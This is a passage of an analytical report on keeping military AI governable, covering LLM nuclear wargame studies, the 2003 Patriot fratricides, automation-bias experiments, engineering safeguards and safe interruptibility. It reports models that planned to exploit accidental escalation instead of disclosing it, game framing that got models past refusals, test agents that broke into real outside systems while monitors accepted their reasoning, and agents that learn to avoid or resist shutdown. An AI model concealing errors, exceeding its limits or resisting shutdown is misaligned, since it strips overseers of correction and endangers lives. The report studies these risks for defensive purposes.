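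A model's openness about its plan is less useful if the model misjudges the danger. Claude once wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened the enemy's cities in the same turn. GPT-5.2 called its nuclear campaign "controlled". A hurried reader might find such passages reassuring because they resemble the work of a careful strategist. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot be sure the models' stated reasons caused their choices. When GPT-5.2 had no deadline, it repeatedly noted that it was losing but did little about it.

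The models in Payne's tournament also produced about 780,000 words, or nearly 1,200 for each decision. A fast reader would need about five minutes to read the text for one decision, which is manageable in a crisis that lasts for days but not after a missile warning.

The simulated accidents are the part of these games most like the malfunctions that governability addresses. A government whose forces have escalated by mistake would normally want to tell the other side quickly. Payne's models could do so in their public statements, but he quotes several whose plans were to exploit the mistake instead. Claude's reasoning was that its accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Gemini's plan was to use its new reputation for recklessness. Payne does not report how often a model admitted an accident, so he may have quoted the most striking cases rather than typical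 ones. They still suggest that a person should give the order to disclose an accident.

### The dispute over what the games measure

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), published in War on the Rocks, proposes that escalation depends on a game's objectives and not on a model's disposition. In its scenario, models played both sides of a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models kept choosing off-ramps until the researchers changed the game, after which the models used nuclear weapons. The study had only three cases, with a few runs each.

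Payne's rules partly explain the models' escalation. His scoring awards territory to whichever side escalates further, and in one scenario he tells the players that survival "requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that strikes first there is partly following instructions. But the rules don't explain everything. The models also had different dispositions, and the rules determined how much those differences affected the outcome. In one scenario about an alliance, with no deadline, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16.

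Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie object, also in War on the Rocks, that such games produce data about language models, not nuclear crises. They attribute the models' escalation to training texts that cover deterrence theory and coercive strategy much more than de-escalation. Their objection rules out using the 95 per cent figure to estimate the chance of nuclear war. It matters much less to an armed force deciding whether to buy a model, because that force needs data about the model.

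The stakes in a game are imaginary, and a model might be more careful if it believed that lives depended on its answer. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and by not mentioning a simulation, but nations named Red and Purple are unconvincing. Presenting a decision as a game can also remove a safeguard. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Refusals don't depend only on this framing, however, since Jensen and colleagues met very few when they asked models for advice to real countries.

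Wording also affects the models' advice in other ways. Some of Touchent's models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In Jensen and colleagues' study, the average share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' actual doctrines. Sentences that stressed a threat to the nation's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the share by at most eight percentage points. These effects make it hard to say that a model has a true inclination. They are also a practical hazard, because two staff officers could describe the same crisis in different words and receive different advice.

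Critics of limiting models to a fixed list of options point out that a real adviser could suggest something else. To test the effect of this limit, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, mostly to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. Across all topics, at least one of two expert reviewers matched 70 per cent of the models' alternatives to the answer the same model usually gave. The fixed list therefore probably distorts the results only moderately, but it leaves out requests for more information, which may be the best response to a doubtful warning.

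The objection most relevant to policy is that many of these games test models as national leaders, while armed forces want them as advisers. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Singer (2026) argues in *AI Won't Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that fear of AI launching weapons distracts researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats. This criticism applies to the games of Payne and of Rivera and colleagues, where a model's choice took effect immediately. It applies less to the Taiwan experiment, where players recommended actions to a president, and to the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, who asked only for recommendations.

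Rivera and colleagues reply that overburdened leaders may come to follow a model's advice with little thought, which would in practice leave the model in charge. That is plausible, but none of these experiments gave a model's advice to a human decision-maker and recorded how the person used it. Jensen and colleagues call for such studies. Without them, the games can show that a model gives erratic or aggressive advice, but not how much of it a competent staff would fail to stop.

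### Using the games to study escalation

Some strategists see the same simulations as a tool for preventing escalation. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a column for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Peters (2026) argues that the Pentagon should use AI and language models to understand escalation pathways. He wants to keep people in launch decisions because he thinks the risks of reducing their role probably outweigh the benefits.

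RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes one way to simulate crises with a language model. Its author, who studies American nuclear strategy, gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier wargames, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint. The author then runs a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times under varying conditions and examines where it stabilises or escalates. The stated aim is to explore possible outcomes, not to predict them. Human experts have time for only a few games, so a planner relying on them could easily miss a sequence of events that occurs once in 200 model runs.

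Running a simulation more times reduces the effect of chance, but it does not make a model resemble a government. If a model plays pacifists and sociopaths similarly, as Lamparth and colleagues found, hundreds of runs with different leaders may be equivalent to hundreds of runs with the same leader. Payne accepts that simulations need to be calibrated against what is known about human reasoning. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which analyses models' private reasoning, likewise does not claim that models mirror human leaders or states.

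These limits matter less when planners use the simulations to collect possibilities and then judge each one themselves. If a simulated crisis escalates because one side moves its missile launchers to protect them, officers can ask whether a real adversary would read the move the same way, regardless of why the model escalated. But they cannot conclude that a plan is safe just because it never led to nuclear war in the simulations.

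## What a commander needs to notice and decide in time

Anyone who wants to stop a military AI system has to get through five steps before the harm becomes irreversible:

1. **Notice** that the system is doing something unintended or dangerous.
2. **Understand** what it is doing and why.
3. **Decide** whether to stop it, after consulting superiors if the rules require that.
4. **Transmit** the order.
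5. **Stop:** the system receives the order and breaks off the action or shuts down.

Let *T* be the time from the start of the behaviour to the point at which its harm becomes irreversible. The intervention succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit + time to stop < *T*

The Pentagon's governability principle covers detection and the ability to stop a system. It does not mention the time that people need in between.

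### A worked example

Suppose a group of armed drones leaves its patrol area and flies towards an enemy radar, which it will attack in 120 seconds. (The numbers here are invented.) The operator takes 20 seconds to notice, 60 to rule out a legitimate change of orders and 90 to get a decision from the unit commander. The order takes 15 seconds to reach the drones, and they need another 5 to break off. The total is 190 seconds, so the order takes effect 70 seconds too late.

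| Change | Time needed | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 s | 120 s | 70 s late |
| Instant radio link and instant shutdown | 170 s | 120 s | 50 s late |
| Operator may order the stop alone (deciding takes 20 s) | 120 s | 120 s | No margin, so still too late |
| The same, with a display of the drones' target and current instructions (understanding takes 25 s) | 85 s | 120 s | 35 s to spare |
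| No change to the human steps, but the drones pause for 300 s when they leave their area | 190 s | 420 s | 230 s to spare |

Understanding and deciding take up 150 of the 190 seconds. A better display and a change in who may give the order can shorten that time enough to close the gap, which better radios and faster shutdown devices alone cannot do.

Even the 85-second version is less safe than it looks, because people's response times vary from one occasion to the next. If a chain's times were normally distributed with a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 20 seconds, about one attempt in six would take more than 120 seconds.

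Commanders also seldom know *T*. For a strike, *T* ends when the weapon can no longer be diverted. For escalation, it may end much earlier, at a moment only the adversary knows, when its radar crew reports approaching drones and its leaders put their missiles on alert.

When opposing systems respond to each other within seconds, training cannot bring the human steps below *T*. An automatic pause then has to cover the first minutes, or people will not get to intervene. For risky tasks, the Defense Innovation Board similarly suggested that an AI system should be able to detect when it has left its domain of use, and should then either ask a human operator for guidance or halt. In the example, a system that reported its own error immediately would save the operator the 20 seconds of noticing, but the remaining steps would still take 170 seconds. If the system kept flying while it waited for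 an answer, it would attack before the answer came.

Pausing also carries risks. An enemy that learns what triggers a pause can cause one on purpose, and a ship whose defences pause during a missile attack may sink. Pauses are therefore better suited to surveillance and attack than to close defence.

### Time for an off-ramp

Stopping a system prevents it from acting again, but leaders must still convince the adversary that what it already did was a mistake. To do so, they need what the Defense Innovation Board called an off-ramp, usually a political or diplomatic step. Off-ramps take time to devise, communicate and carry out, and the board thought digital systems were more likely than some physical ones to leave too little time.

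A system that gives its operator just enough time to stop it may still leave the two governments far too little time to reach a settlement. In the drone example, a stop after 119 seconds satisfies the inequality, but the operator's government must still find out what happened, agree on an explanation and send it, and the other government must read it and believe it. That could easily take hours, while both sides' forces remain on alert.

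The board named three measures that could give leaders more time:

- Limits on the type or amount of force that a system may use. These keep the first mistakes small enough to explain.
- Separation of AI cyber systems from one another, so that an error in one does not set off the rest.
- Layered authorisation, in which an operation needs further approval at successive stages.

All three slow operations down, but armed forces mostly buy AI to speed them up. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a July speech, Daryl Kimball warns that a faster tempo may endanger human oversight of key decisions and of the plans behind them. The plans matter because a leader with only minutes to act, such as a president who has just received a missile warning, can hardly invent a way to back down and will have to choose from those the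 staff prepared. If software drafts plans faster than officers can read them, the officers may not discover until the crisis that a plan contains no such option.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. People had a chance to prevent both losses.

The Patriot is an air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a human is in the loop because the system fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, a human is on the loop because the system fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. The Patriot therefore already let operators disengage it, as the governability principle would later require.

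The Tornado was returning to base on 22 March when the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired in self-defence, killing both men in the aircraft. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Holding fire was the right decision, and it required no order to anyone.

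Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and that the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed. The inquiry also found the Patriot's classification criteria too loose for the known Iraqi threat. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode" for reasons related to its communications equipment. The crew still had to decide whether to fire, so the term probably means that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters. If so, the crew would have found it harder to ask whether friendly aircraft were due.

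After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. Batteries kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire. The radar then showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile, and the missile hit the F-18.

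Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The standby arrangement was meant as a safeguard, but it turned a routine order to prepare into an order to fire. Nobody aborted the missile in flight. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. If they did not know, they had a working way to stop the missile but no reason to use it.

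An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He has an interest in this interpretation because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but the record largely supports him. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study done after the accidents, reports that operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified targets. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines.

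The Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s built to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The lower airspace over Iraq was far more crowded. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of 41,000 aircraft flights in the first 30 days of the war, and nine missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter. In effect, the Army used the software in conditions its engineers had not developed it for. American Patriots engaged 11 targets in the campaign, and two of them were friendly aircraft. The other nine were ballistic missiles, all of which were intercepted, and this helps to explain why crews trusted the system.

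Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) shifts attention further than Hawley does from crews to how armed forces buy and develop software. Another of its cases is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. If so, training operators to be more alert will achieve little unless designers also change what the operators see and control. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* combines the two views by looking for causes in the user, the technical design and the organisation. The F-18 accident had causes of all three kinds: a director who lost track of the mode, a system that fired once it was made ready, and an army that taught its crews to trust the machine.

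### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the Tornado's attackers did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should have taken.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or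 wrong at random. The experimenters told participants that it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that the algorithm's testing or the analyst's training was either extensive or still under way.

People's willingness to change their answer after advice from the AI depended on how much they already knew about AI. The estimated chance that they would do so was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, however, and the measure counts every change of answer, including sensible ones after correct advice, so it is only indirect evidence of whether people relied on the AI too much.

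Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These are shares of all trials in those rounds, including trials with correct advice. Among trials with wrong advice, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and AI background, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

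That is good news for armies, but the study cannot show that military training caused the difference. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. The cadets were volunteers, and they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the statistical adjustment may not fully account for this gap in skill.

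The cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign that aversion is far more common than automation bias. The cadets' figure is probably much too high, because the count seems to include many cadets who were right the first time, received AI advice that matched their answer and rightly kept it. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 516 trials for the cadets is close to the number of easier rounds that would have included any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions, or about 524).

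A commander who learns only to distrust machines may reject correct information, with deadly results. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

In an Australian experiment, simulated AI advice made no statistically significant difference to officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot, whether the advice was correct or wrong. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets play a gunner protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger might be holding a weapon or something harmless such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips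 carried correct labels imitating the output of image-recognition software, some carried wrong labels, and others had none.

The experimenters had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, so the cadets may have ignored every label. The cadets could also see the stranger for themselves, whereas a Patriot operator sees a symbol that reflects software's interpretation, so this result offers little reassurance about radar screens or intelligence summaries. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

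Senior officers say they want control over AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. The survey measured attitudes to hypothetical systems, and the Patriot crews' commanders might have given similar answers before the war.

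None of these experiments tests for errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because nothing prompts them to look for it. These errors matter most for the first step of an intervention. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect them, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to change an answer. Someone supervising an autonomous system may get no prompt and have to notice that something is wrong while the screen looks normal, perhaps after months without a problem. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A supervisor is therefore probably less likely to catch a failure in a more reliable system, although such a system fails less often.

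### What the person in charge needs

Most basically, the supervisor needs live information about what the system is doing, what it will do next if nobody interferes and what effect an order will have. A warning on the tactical director's screen that ready launchers would fire at once might have saved the F-18. But more data is not always better. Hawley points out that automation often leaves operators with less to do but more status indicators to watch, and that people are bad at watching for long periods when nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study of the Patriot accidents, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

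Supervisors also have to know where the system is likely to fail. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that operators and users should understand the potential consequences of deploying a system "to its full extent". It wanted designers to catalogue possible failures, such as enemy manipulation and misunderstandings between people and machines, for users as well as engineers. The West Point experiment suggests that people use this kind of information. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The Australian cadets were warned only in general terms that labels might be wrong, and they seem to have disregarded the labels altogether. Telling a crew that the software confuses diving aircraft with missiles is probably more useful than telling them to be careful.

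Whoever is likely to notice the problem first should have the authority to stop the system. In the drone example, getting a decision from the unit commander takes 90 of the 190 seconds, more than any other step. Permission to fire, however, can rest with a higher command when there is time to ask. After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too soon for a crew to ask permission, though luckily no more came after the change.

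An operator who can stop a system without approval may do so when the commander badly needs it, for reasons the operator doesn't know. A reasonable compromise would let the operator order a short pause but require the unit commander's approval to extend it. The pause would prevent immediate harm and give the commander time to find out whether it was justified.

Commanders and crews need practice to act quickly on this knowledge and authority. The Defense Innovation Board recommended AI training for everyone from junior personnel to senior leaders, starting early in their careers. General courses will help people ask better questions, but they will not teach a crew how a particular system behaves when it fails. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board, another Pentagon advisory panel, which called in 2004 for Patriot training with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises."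 The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, it had not lengthened the training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

Hawley doubts that practice can ever be enough. Simulators cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which human judgement matters most, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous system. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise one reliably. He does not oppose such systems, since a crew facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles has no alternative. But if he is right, designers should not count on an alert human as the main safeguard, and the case for automatic pauses is stronger.

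Finally, people must be able to stop a system wrongly without damaging their careers. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite has found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. For a supervisor on the loop, inaction means letting the machine continue. An officer who lets a ship's defences fire on an airliner can say that the system was working as the Navy intended, but one who halts them just before a missile hits will have to explain the decision. Commanders can partly correct this imbalance by reviewing every stop and punishing none made in good faith. Complete immunity would go too far, because a needless stop can kill the people the system was protecting. None of the experiments varied the penalty for a wrong stop, so nobody knows how much difference such a policy would make.

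### Measuring control

American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined this requirement, and that officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting it. Legal duties to preserve human judgement risk being met in the same way if nobody measures whether the person could have changed the outcome.

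Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a measure for AI agents that follow instructions in ordinary language and plan their own actions. The Control Quality Score combines six quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- how closely the agent's interpretation of its instructions matches what the operator meant
- how much its behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the change the operator wanted
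- how closely its confidence in its assessments matches the operator's
- how much remains of its "irreversibility budget"
- how recently the operator confirmed a summary of its state
- what share of the agents in a group are responsive and behaving consistently

The score equals the lowest of the six values. An average could stay high even if one value fell sharply, for example because an agent understood its orders perfectly but no longer obeyed corrections. Above 0.8, the agents operate normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the operator checks them more often. Below 0.6 they may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they go into a predefined safe state.

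The irreversibility budget limits the damage that can build up through small actions by requiring a human decision before they add up to a major one. Each action uses between 0 and 1 point, depending on how hard it is to reverse. When the agent has used all the points the commander allotted, it pauses until a person authorises it to continue.

Sahoo illustrates the method with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data indicating an important target nearby. Three drones accept the data, and the score falls to 0.64. Five minutes later, the commander tells all the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but redirects only 40 per cent of its sensor time. The score falls to 0.58, and the drones are no longer allowed to take irreversible actions. The commander then resets the beliefs of the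 drone that did not fully comply, and the score has risen to 0.86 by minute 45.

The example shows why an acknowledgement is weak evidence of control. Sahoo sensibly proposes that the control system occasionally send small corrections that look like routine orders, to test whether the drones comply. But the scenario is invented, and the score has not been tried on real forces. Some of its components would be hard to measure in combat, where few operators would have time to state a numerical confidence in each important assessment. The timescale is also generous, since the commander's correction comes five minutes after the false data, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide.

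A bigger weakness is that the score is a better measure of the machine than of the operator. It records when the operator last confirmed a status summary, but people can confirm a summary without understanding it. The tactical director in 2003 could have confirmed that his batteries were in automatic mode and still forgotten it when the alarm came.

Examiners could use the inequality to test control more directly, by introducing faults into exercises without warning, recording how long each of the five steps took and comparing the total with *T*. If a unit stopped the system in time in 95 of 100 trials, that would be evidence of control that a rule about humans in the loop cannot provide, and the recorded times would show which step to improve. Crews expect trouble in an exercise, so they would probably do better than in a real crisis, but the tests can still expose serious problems. Hawley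 reported in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

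## How a deployed system can be stopped

A supervisor who notices a fault in time and has the authority to stop the system can do so only if the system responds to the order. Some safeguards must be activated by a person, while others activate automatically under certain conditions.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate supervisor: simple software that checks the system's commands against fixed rules | A command that breaks a rule | Nobody wrote a rule for the danger, or the supervisor relies on the same faulty sensor as the system |
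| Hardware interlock: a device that makes an action physically impossible | A physical condition, such as an open firing circuit | Parts jam or wear out, or crews bypass a device that gets in their way |
| Preset limits on force | The system reaches its permitted number of shots, area or time, or selects a type of weapon it may not use | One permitted shot at the wrong target can be enough to start a crisis |
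| Circuit breaker: an automatic pause | Activity passes a threshold, such as five engagements in a minute | Slow escalation stays below the threshold, or an enemy trips the breaker on purpose |
| Decoupling: separation of linked systems | Usually nothing, because the separation is permanent | A forgotten connection remains, or the separated systems cannot warn each other |
| Layered authorisation | An operation reaches a stage that needs fresh approval | Approval comes too late, or officers give it out of habit |
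| Domain check | Conditions no longer match those for which engineers tested the system | Unfamiliar conditions resemble familiar ones too closely for the check to register them |

In the hypothetical strait encounter, where Blue's destroyer fired a missile at Red's frigate after 32 seconds, several of these measures would have prevented the launch. A limit on force could have barred automatic fire at crewed ships. A circuit breaker could have paused Blue's weapons when the first boat sank, and decoupling could have kept the loss of a boat from triggering the destroyer's missiles. The limit on force is the most dependable of the three because it works without anyone having to detect a fault. It is also the most dangerous if Red's attack is real, because the destroyer could not fire on the frigate until its captain approved.

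### Keeping the supervisor separate

Milo Medin of the Defense Innovation Board suggested running the supervisor on "a dedicated processor", according to Federal News Network, and compared this to existing IT practice. A separate processor protects the supervisor from a crash or a corrupted update in the system it controls.

Running the supervisor on a separate processor does not help if it receives the same false data as the main computer. Suppose the supervisor blocks a drone from firing within 20 kilometres of a border, and an enemy feeds the drone's satellite-navigation receiver a false position 30 kilometres from the border. If the supervisor uses the same receiver, it will allow a shot from inside the 20-kilometre limit. It needs another source of position data, such as an inertial sensor that calculates position from the drone's own movements.

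Engineers also have to decide what happens if the supervisor fails. If the weapon can fire only while it receives a steady all-clear signal, the failure blocks it. A weapon that can fire unless it receives a stop signal would be left unsupervised, and the crew may not find out until they need to stop it. The first design is safer for an offensive weapon, but it could disable a ship's defences during a missile attack.

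Preset limits can be an even simpler way to stop a weapon. The Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from its operator. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the 2012 version limited only time, and concludes that the Pentagon must now limit any autonomous weapon it fields in both time and area. These limits work without a radio link or an alert operator, but they lose much of their value if a commander sets a large area and a long duration.

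### Leaving the domain of use

Some departures from a system's domain of use are easy to detect. For example, a drone can compare its altitude, location and the weather with fixed limits. It is much harder to tell whether a camera image differs from the training images in a way that matters. Engineers can measure how far the image lies from the training data, or run several differently trained models and treat disagreement as a warning. Both methods can miss an unfamiliar object that resembles a familiar one.

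As with missile warnings, most reports of a rare event may be false. If a system leaves its domain in one hour out of 1,000, a check that wrongly reports a departure in 1 per cent of normal hours will give about ten false reports for each real departure. A crew that faced ten needless halts for each useful one would probably look for a way to turn the check off.

A system that reports a problem can ask a human for instructions if the link is open and it can wait safely, but every question needs a default action in case no answer comes. The Defense Innovation Board also recommended "graceful failure" for complex systems, which means losing functions step by step instead of all at once. A drone that no longer recognises its surroundings could lock its weapons first, keep sending pictures, and turn back only if the problem persists. The board thought such measures less important for low-risk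 tasks with mature technology.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real. One stopped its attack when it recognised the mistake, while another broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic also found that monitors reading the models' reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because they accepted the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

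A domain check should measure something outside the model, such as the network addresses it contacts. The system also needs a permitted way to stop without completing its task.

### Learning systems that avoid the off switch

A system that learns from experience may also learn from being stopped. The Defense Innovation Board wanted designs that permit "safe interruptibility" where appropriate, so that operators can interrupt a learning system without distorting what it learns. The idea dates from 2016, when *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, examined it for reinforcement learning. In this method, a program (the "agent") tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward.

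In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. If each trip counts as one job, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners care more about the boxes outside. This happens because the robot treats the shutdowns as part of the task, although nobody intended them to affect what it learned.

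The same incentive could lead an agent to disable its off switch or, more subtly, to avoid places where people can stop it. In another example in the paper, an agent can earn a reward of 1 per step in a place where people sometimes interrupt it, or 0.9 in a place where they never do. If interruptions are frequent enough, it learns to stay permanently where it earns 0.9. A drone that learned this way might come to spend its time out of range of its operators' radio signals. If an interruption leads to extra reward, the agent may instead learn to provoke it, for instance by misbehaving so that someone carries it back to its charger.

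The remedy that Orseau and Armstrong propose has two parts. First, pressing the button temporarily replaces the agent's chosen behaviour with another policy, such as "stop moving". The interruption then no longer looks like an event in the outside world, such as rain. Second, the learning rule must ignore the replacement when it estimates how good an action was. Two standard rules differ in exactly this respect:

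- **Q-learning:** value of an action = immediate reward + *γ* × value of the *best* next action
- **Sarsa:** value of an action = immediate reward + *γ* × value of the next action *actually taken*

Here *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For simplicity, we can treat it as almost 1 and look only at the next step. Once the robot is outside, its best next action is to carry a box, which is worth 1, but half the time the button forces it to stop, which is worth 0. Q-learning values going outside at about 1, so the robot keeps going outside. Sarsa averages the two outcomes to about 0.5, so the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change: after an interruption, it has to use the action the agent would have chosen, not the one the button forced on it.

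The proof requires that a press of the button sometimes has no effect while the agent is learning, because an agent that always stops at the same point can never explore what lies beyond it. The chance of failure shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Under one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to 1, the button would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. The published guarantee is therefore not good enough for a weapon that continues to learn in the field. Armed forces can avoid this problem by finishing the training in a simulator or on a test range and deploying a system that no longer learns.

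Safe interruptibility also means that the agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. This removes the motive to resist interruption but leaves the agent no reason to prepare for it. A drone trained this way would not hold back fuel for a recall unless its designers separately required a reserve.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, where the agent knows in advance when it must stop and should plan its work around that. A ceasefire that begins at midnight is one example. An agent rewarded for destroying targets would have an incentive to attack as many as possible before midnight, which could wreck the ceasefire.

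### What carries over to language-model agents

The warehouse problem does not arise in the same form for today's language-model agents. Their developers normally fix the model's parameters before deployment, so stopping an agent mid-task does not change how it behaves next time. The problem returns if the developer later trains the model on records of its work and counts interrupted tasks as failures.

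The proof itself does not apply to these models, which developers commonly train with policy-search methods. These methods adjust behaviour directly towards higher reward, without the table of action values that Q-learning and Sarsa use, and Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether they can easily be made safely interruptible. The proof also assumes that the designers have specified the right rewards, which is difficult even for simple tasks.

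A language-model agent may also have a reason to avoid shutdown that it did not learn from interruptions. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that an agent that pursues goals and understands its situation well enough can work out that being switched off would keep it from achieving them, and by default it will resist. Some current models have resisted shutdown in tests. Removing the effect of past interruptions from training would not prevent such resistance, because it comes from reasoning about the future.

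Imposing the stop on the agent from outside is the part of the 2016 proposal that carries over best. Telling a language model to stop is the weakest method, because the model has to interpret the message and comply. Operators have more control if they can end the program, cancel its passwords and cut its network connection without the model's cooperation. They also have to stop any other agents the model has started. These measures don't reverse an order the agent has already passed to a weapon or a person.

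### Who controls the switch

An off switch also gives an enemy a way to attack the system. Orseau and Armstrong specify that their agent should respond only to the people and signals its designers have chosen, such as a digitally signed message. An enemy who can forge the signature can switch off a whole force.

The US government has raised a similar worry about Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier. In a court filing reported by The News in March 2026, it argued that the company could try to disable its AI or change the AI's behaviour during military operations if it felt that its "red lines" were being crossed. Anthropic denied having this power in another case, telling a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

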